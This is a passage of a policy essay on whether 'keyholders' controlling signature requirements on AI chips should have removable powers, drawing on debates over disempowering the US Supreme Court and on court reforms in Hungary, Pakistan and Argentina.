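These rules would make keyholders hard to bypass partly by making their powers hard to remove. Keyholders would be unelected, and an elected government might have good reasons to overrule them. The law professors Ryan Doerfler and Samuel Moyn have made a similar argument about the US Supreme Court. *Democrats Can Do More Than Pack the Court*, in Chicago Policy Review, outlines their view that reformers worry too much about who sits on the Court and too little about how much power it has.

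Doerfler and Moyn see the Supreme Court as an extra obstacle for any ambitious law that has already passed Congress. Even a Court full of progressives could at best choose not to block it. They therefore favour "disempowering reform", which would return power to elected politicians. A moderate version might stop the Supreme Court from reviewing one climate law, while a more ambitious version would stop all courts from hearing cases about climate legislation. They also expect disempowering reform to provoke less retaliation than adding justices would, because the parties would have less reason to fight over seats on a weaker Court.

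Critics reply that courts protect minorities from hostile majorities. Supporters answer that the Supreme Court has also struck down laws meant to protect minorities. Doerfler adds that voters can remove a Congress that abuses its power. Leah Litman, a law professor who supports jurisdiction stripping, thinks Congress should first make itself more democratic, for example by fixing electoral districts drawn to favour one party.

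Other doubts are more practical. A commission appointed by President Biden pointed out that taking cases away from only the Supreme Court would leave them with lower federal courts, which might disagree with one another, and would not necessarily give Congress the last word. Daniel Epps, another law professor, expects the justices to find a way around most limits, though he also thinks the threat of losing jurisdiction could make them more cautious.

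Hungary and Pakistan give little support to the idea that weakening a court calms the struggle over its members. Fidesz limited the Constitutional Court's powers and still chose all its judges. Pakistan's coalition moved the most important cases to a new court and took control of the first appointments to it. Neither government was attempting the reform that Doerfler and Moyn have in mind, so these cases do not refute their proposal, but they suggest that a government can limit a court's powers and also choose its judges. Hungary's voters did remove Fidesz, as Doerfler's argument would predict, but only after four terms.

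A well-meant reform can also set a precedent for later abuse. Daly (2022), in *“Good” Court-Packing?*, proposes examining a reform's political context, stated purpose, alternatives and procedure, and the risk that a later government will repeat it. In Daly's example, Argentina changed its Supreme Court's membership in the 1980s with good intentions, and later presidents abused the precedent. The same risk exists when a government removes a body's powers. Hungary's new majority had a reasonable democratic argument for ending the Budget Council's veto, and a future majority with worse intentions could use the same argument against another body.

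Keyholders would have a weaker claim to permanent power than a constitutional court. They would have no long record of protecting rights, and their decisions could delay medical research or leave a country behind its rivals. It would be hard to justify giving them a veto that nobody could take away. But elected politicians can have the final say without being able to use it quickly.

A key system could include a separate route for abolishing it. The parliaments of the participating countries could hold their own keys, and the guarantee processors could accept an order to remove the signature requirement if most of those parliaments had signed it and a year had passed. Petrie and Aarne's design seems to allow this, since updates can depend on conditions other than the number of signatures. The keyholders could not block the order, but opponents would have a year to organise, and some of the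 countries would probably hold elections in that time. The delay would also keep badly behaved keyholders in place for that year. A party that expected to stay in office for a decade could wait out the delay if it had allies in enough of the other parliaments.

Drafters could limit the harm in the meantime by listing uses that keyholders could never block. Petrie and colleagues include "irrevocably allowed workloads" among the possible basic rules for their chips. Such a list could reassure hospitals, universities and small companies that nobody would switch off their computers in a political dispute. But nobody could repeal the exemption either, so defining it by the number of chips would be safer than defining it by the purpose of the work.
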